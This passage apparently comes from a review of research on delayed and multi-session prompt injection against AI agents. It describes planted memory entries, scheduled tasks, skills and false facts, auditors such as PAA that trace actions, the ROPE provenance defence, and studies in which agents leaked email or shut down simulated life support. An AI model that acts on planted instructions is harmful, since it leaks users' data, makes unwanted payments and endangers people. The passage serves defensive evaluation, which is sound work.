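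About 60 percent of the combinations tried on Claude Code succeeded, and 75 percent of those on Codex. Liu and colleagues warn against reading these as attack success rates, because the number of attempts and the choice of goals varied. They then kept at most one successful attack for each normal run, and reviewers removed the doubtful ones. That left 479 attacks, each paired with the normal run it was based on. In 387 of them the agent still delivered everything the user asked for, and 180 of the attacks took four or more material steps.

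The collection includes only attacks that worked. The pairs therefore show that staged injection is feasible against these two agents, for many goals and in many kinds of work. They don't show how common it would be, or whether the same text would work a second time on the same task.

### Tracing an action before it takes effect

A defender who wants to stop the third refund also has a credit assignment problem. Just before each action takes effect, the defender has to decide whether planted text caused it. Unlike an outside attacker, the defender can read the whole record so far, but has to decide from a single run without knowing the outcome.

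Liu and colleagues used their pairs to test this. They collected 3,112 messages and tool calls that would send something out, make a lasting change or deliver a result. Reviewers marked 1,140 of these actions for blocking because their effects depended on the planted text and advanced the attacker's goal. The other 471 actions in the attacked runs were ordinary work and should pass, as should all 1,501 in the normal runs. The auditing program is given the record up to the action, but not whether there has been an attack.

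The marking rule is close to the definition of a deviating action, but it relies on people comparing two runs instead of on measured probabilities.

Blocking every action that draws on text an outsider could have written would have stopped 84 to 100 percent of the actions that should pass, because agents use such text all the time. The researchers' auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), instead splits an action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and the decision to act. A language model then identifies what supplied each value and what guided each decision. In the refund case, copying the amount from the added record is ordinary use of data. PAA flags the agent's use of that record as a reason to pay again, because the user never gave the record that authority and other evidence contradicts it.

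The table compares PAA with two earlier auditors, ARGUS and VIGIL, all using Claude Sonnet 5. It covers only tool calls because ARGUS and VIGIL don't judge final messages.

| Auditor | Agent | Harmful calls blocked | Other calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Code | 86.9% | 7.0% |
| ARGUS | Claude Code | 75.4% | 48.1% |
| VIGIL | Claude Code | 29.7% | 20.9% |
| PAA | Codex | 87.5% | 7.1% |
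| ARGUS | Codex | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| VIGIL | Codex | 50.4% | 28.5% |

The advantage depends partly on which model does the auditing. With GPT-5.5 on the Codex runs, ARGUS caught more harmful calls than PAA (90.4 against 77.3 percent) but also blocked far more legitimate ones (38.7 against 14.5 percent).

More than a third of the actions in this test were harmful, which makes false alarms look like less of a problem than they would be in practice. Over the full set of Claude Code actions, PAA blocked 86 percent of the harmful ones and 6 percent of the harmless ones. If one action in a thousand were harmful, those rates would give about 70 false alarms for every harmful action blocked.

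PAA also judges causes by reading a log, and Zhang's coin-toss example shows that a log may not reveal what the agent would otherwise have done. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PAA would miss a steering claim that an attacker disguised as plain data if nothing the auditor could see contradicted it. They didn't test attacks designed to fool the auditor. Even with ordinary attacks, PAA caught only 33 to 78 percent of harmful actions in code review, depending on the agent and the auditing model. When it missed one, it had often judged the effect too minor to matter or failed to connect a final message with a report that the attack had already corrupted.

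### Planting in one session, triggering in another

A defender can find the cause of the third refund in the same record as the refund, but when an agent has lasting memory, harm can appear in a later session than its cause. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryoverBench, a set of 101 attack tasks on personal assistants, to measure what happens after the session with the planted text has ended.

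Thirty-five of the tasks aim at immediate harm. In another 36, the attacker wants the agent to write an instruction into its memory file, which the surrounding software adds to the prompt in every later session. In the remaining 30, the attacker wants a new entry in the agent's list of scheduled tasks. The software wakes the agent every half hour to carry out that list, with no user present. Each time an attack successfully planted an instruction or entry, the researchers ran five later sessions, each with a fresh agent that inherited only the files.

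The early action here is writing to memory or the schedule, and the completion rate is the share of planted instructions that later trigger. An instruction counts as triggered in the table if it caused harm in at least one of the five sessions.

| Model | Scheduled tasks planted (of 30) | Later triggered | Memories planted (of 36) | Later triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
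| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 25 | 24 | 19 |

In total, 58 of the 62 planted scheduled tasks and 48 of the 61 planted memories went on to cause harm. Some of the individual rates are based on very few plants. GPT-5.4's 100 percent rate for scheduled tasks comes from a single plant, and even three triggers out of three are compatible with a true rate of about 30 percent.

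In these results, the write is a good early signal of later harm. The five models rank in the same order by scheduled tasks accepted as by harm. For memory, the two rankings differ only in that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 swap places. GLM-5 often hesitated to send anything to an unfamiliar address and asked the user instead. When a scheduled task triggered it with no user to ask, it usually went ahead.

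A test that covers only the first session and checks only for the harm itself would usually find nothing. In one case, GLM-5 was sorting an inbox when it followed a request in an email to add a weekly report to its own schedule. The session ended with the inbox sorted and nobody harmed. At the next wake-up, the agent sent a colleague a report containing the attacker's link.

An evaluation that checks only later sessions can also miss harm. In another case, GLM-5 stored an instruction to copy the user's social media posts to an outside address, and sent the first copy straight away. It sent no copies in the five later sessions, so Xu and colleagues count the attack as failed.

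Most planted instructions still caused harm in the fifth later session. Of the 62 scheduled tasks, 55 caused harm in the first later session and 50 in the fifth. For the 61 memories, the numbers were 40 and 41. The file stays the same from one session to the next, so each fresh agent faces almost the same input. Results were less stable when the researchers moved the memory attacks to Hermes, another program for running agents. With Qwen, 8 of 12 planted memories triggered in the first session and 4 in the fifth. With GLM-5, the count fell from 2 of 9 to none. These agents found messages that earlier sessions had sent and concluded that the job was done, although the planted note was still there.

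Repeated triggering also makes the usual success rate a poor measure of damage. Suppose one injection leaks a document immediately in 40 percent of runs. Another plants a weekly task in only 10 percent of runs, but the task then leaks a document nine weeks out of ten. If nobody notices for 20 weeks, the first injection causes an average of 0.4 leaks per run and the second causes 1.8.

Most of the protection in CarryoverBench came when models were deciding what to save. Adding general safety principles to the prompt reduced the number of scheduled tasks GLM-5 accepted from 12 to one, but Qwen accepted 29 instead of 28. The accepted tasks triggered about as often as before. In a separate test, the researchers told three models that they could edit or delete suspicious entries in their stored files, and none ever did.

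### What the user asks for next

A planted memory also takes effect only if the user makes a suitable request. In the main tests, the later request was a natural follow-up to the original task. Xu and colleagues then tried other requests on GLM-5 and Qwen. Of the 34 planted memories the two models had accepted between them, 20 triggered when the user repeated the original request and 20 when the user rephrased it. None triggered when the user made a different request in the same field or an unrelated one. The triggering rates for memory are therefore closer to an upper limit than to the rates a user with varied requests would see.

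A badly chosen request can also make a vulnerable agent look safe. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 versions of commercial models over four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them, and the document it finds contains a rule to send copies of all email to the attacker. Two sessions of other work follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

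GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, even though they had usually stored the attacker's address. But only one of those 120 runs sent any email. The user had asked for a draft and supplied no content for it. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs, Haiku 4.5 in six of 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol in five of 20. These leaks show that the earlier zeros were not evidence of resistance, but the new request added both content and permission to send, so the test can't show which mattered more.

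The content of the agent's memory predicted a leak better than whether the agent had saved anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 in the second test, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory ended in a leak. None of the other 23 runs did, and in those the memory held a warning, a reminder to verify the rule, or no mention of the address. Three other models called the save tool in most of their runs but never stored the attacker's address. A search that counted save calls would treat all those calls as progress.

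Planting an instruction is easier in this test than in most real cases, because the user has asked the agent to save whatever rules it finds. Leong's work also shows that a fault in the test can easily make an agent look safe. In an earlier version, a bug in the memory tool discarded the stored instruction. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs when the bug was put back, and in all ten without it.

An agent can sometimes cause the harm without recalling its stored notes. Removing the tool that recalls them stopped the leaks in eight of nine open models that Leong ran locally. But three models on a hosted service looked up the attacker's document again and leaked in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs.

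### Attacks that seem to fail at first

How much a single-session test misses depends on what the attacker stores. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds four versions of each of 474 attack cases, 1,896 in all. In one version, the attack has to succeed within a single request. In the other three, it stays in the conversation history, in memory or in a skill (a reusable set of written instructions) until a later request.

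The attacks used three kinds of planted content: an instruction to carry out later, an instruction that first makes the agent ask the user for missing information, and a false fact. The table shows success rates averaged over seven models.

| Planted content | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that first needs information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
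| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The single-request test could also misrank models. For ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked safer than DeepSeek-R1, with an attack success rate of 6.2 percent compared with 17.9 percent. When the instruction was in a skill, the rate was 92.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

False facts most resemble the bookkeeping attack, because the user later asks for the kind of action the attacker needs. In one case, an agent given a single request asked for confirmation before deleting a product from an online shop. In the delayed version, the user later asked it to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted the one whose number the attacker had supplied. The higher rate for false facts is therefore due to the later request as well as the delay.

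Whether an agent saved the injected content predicted harm less well here than in CarryoverBench. When the attacker targeted skills, agents updated a skill in 81.3 percent of runs with an ordinary instruction and 65.6 percent of runs with a false fact. But the instruction caused harm in 39.2 percent of runs, compared with 58.8 percent for the false fact. This means about 48 percent of updates led to harm with the instruction and about 90 percent with the false fact. A search that counted updates would therefore have selected the less harmful attack, just as it would have selected injection A over B.

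Li and colleagues also retried stored attacks that had not yet caused harm, giving the agent another triggering request in a fresh session with no new text from the attacker. For instructions in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of stored attacks that had succeeded from 41.0 to 85.6 percent. A second attempt with the same 41 percent chance would have raised it only to about 65 percent, so the fresh session itself seems to have helped the attacker, perhaps because the agent could no longer see the conversation in which it had not followed the instructions. With skills, the extra attempt raised success only from 27.2 to 28.6 percent.

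Delay reduced attack success most when the attack was in the conversation itself. Success for false facts in the conversation fell from 62.7 to 40.7 percent as the researchers put more harmless requests before the triggering one, up to a total of 20 interactions. For false facts in skills, it fell only from 68.5 to 63.1 percent. A tester who sees an attack fail should therefore check what it left behind before concluding that the agent is safe.

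### Harm that builds up while the agent watches

In some systems the harmful action comes early and its consequences take hours to appear. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with four crew members. An episode has up to 24 shifts of four hours. From the seventh shift on, an attacker attaches messages to genuine readings to persuade the agent that keeping the crew alive is not its job. The attacker can't change the readings or operate the equipment, so the agent can see the air getting worse and can turn life support back on at any time.

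The table covers episodes in which the system prompt had told the agent to treat the message channel as its own assignment.

| Model | Episodes | Shut down life support | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original prompt | 16 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants, extended prompt | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
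| GPT-6, three variants | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support in 13 episodes across several descriptions of the channel. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5 of 10, though nobody died. These results don't reliably rank the models, because Habdank mostly used messages that had already worked against a model family, and the two GPT-5.6 rows also differ in the prompt and the messages. The description of the channel mattered a great deal. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six episodes when the prompt described the messages as Grok's assignment, but in none of six when the prompt described the same text as coming from a peer.

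How well the first shutdown measures harm depends on the model. It predicted the deaths almost perfectly for Grok 4.6, but would have greatly overstated them for GPT-5.6 with the extended prompt, because those agents usually turned life support back on, more often when carbon dioxide was high. Across all channels, half of the agents in episodes with a shutdown restored life support at least once. More than half of those then turned it off again, so a check at any single moment could have given the wrong result.

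A test can also end too soon to show the full harm. The whole crew died in only two of Grok 4.7's six episodes, the two in which it acted earliest, in shifts 8 and 9. In the other four, it cut life support in shift 15 and kept it off until the episode ended. One crew member died in three of those four, and more might have died in a longer test.

Habdank judges the attacks mainly by the agent's commands, not by deaths, because the simulator gives every crew member a small random chance of dying. At least one crew member died in 19 of 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown.

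The attacker in this study sends new text every shift, so no single message has to keep its influence for days. But in 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent acted before any message had named the equipment. In those episodes, a search for an explicit order that the agent followed would have found none.

### Checking where a value came from

Defences that look for suspicious text or behaviour can miss delayed harm, because there may be little of either when the harm occurs. A defence can instead check where the values in an action came from. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the sensitive arguments of tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment.

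ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source: the user's request and account identity, an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed payments. At the start of a task, a language model that reads only trusted text selects a rule for each sensitive argument. Ordinary code then checks every call that would change something. If rule m applies to an argument with value v, the call can go ahead only if

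v ∈ Adm_t(m)

where Adm_t(m) is the set of values that rule m admits at step t. For rules about origin, these are the values that appear in full in an accepted source the agent has read so far.

In the bookkeeping case, the rule might accept an account number only from the request or from the record of earlier payments. The attacker's number appears only in the supplier's document, so ROPE would refuse the payment at step 6. It would do so however many steps the number had spent in the agent's notes, because ROPE labels each piece of text with its origin when it arrives, and nothing the agent later writes can change that label. Ma and colleagues report that AgentLAB's long-horizon attacks failed against ROPE.

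Under ROPE, more direct attacks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, succeeded between 0.2 and 0.3 percent of the time on four models, compared with 49.6 percent for an unprotected agent using GPT-4o mini. Even without an attack, ROPE reduced the share of tasks the GPT-4o mini agent completed from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. The rate under ROPE was still twice the 18.3 percent under DRIFT, the best of the other strong defences.

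The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the platform must identify senders and records correctly. An attacker who took over a named supplier's real mailbox would get past the check. Second, the agent must not be able to copy unchecked values into the protected records. Third, someone must have listed every tool and argument that can cause harm.

These assumptions may fail when instructions are stored. If a company treated its agent's memory file as a trusted record, an account number that an attacker planted there last week would pass this week's check. Scheduled tasks raise a different problem, because ROPE takes its rules from the user's request and a scheduled wake-up comes with no new request. Strict rules could then block a weekly report that the user had set up, unless the system also kept the original request as a trusted source.

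ROPE also rejects some correct values. It would reject a first payment to a new supplier if the account number appeared only in an ordinary document, even one the user had named. It would also reject a total that the agent had calculated correctly if the figure didn't appear in any accepted source.

The guarantee from Ma and colleagues does not cover some kinds of harm. The wording of an email is often unrestricted, so an attacker's link could still reach a legitimate recipient. An injection can also lead the agent to choose the wrong value from an accepted source, or to use a correct value for an action the user did not want.

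The third refund is an example of the last kind. Its order, amount and payee matched the shop's own records, so a rule that accepted values from those records would probably let it through. The false record had supplied the reason for paying, which ROPE doesn't check. The shop could require the user to name every refund in the request, but that would stop the two refunds that were due as well as the third.
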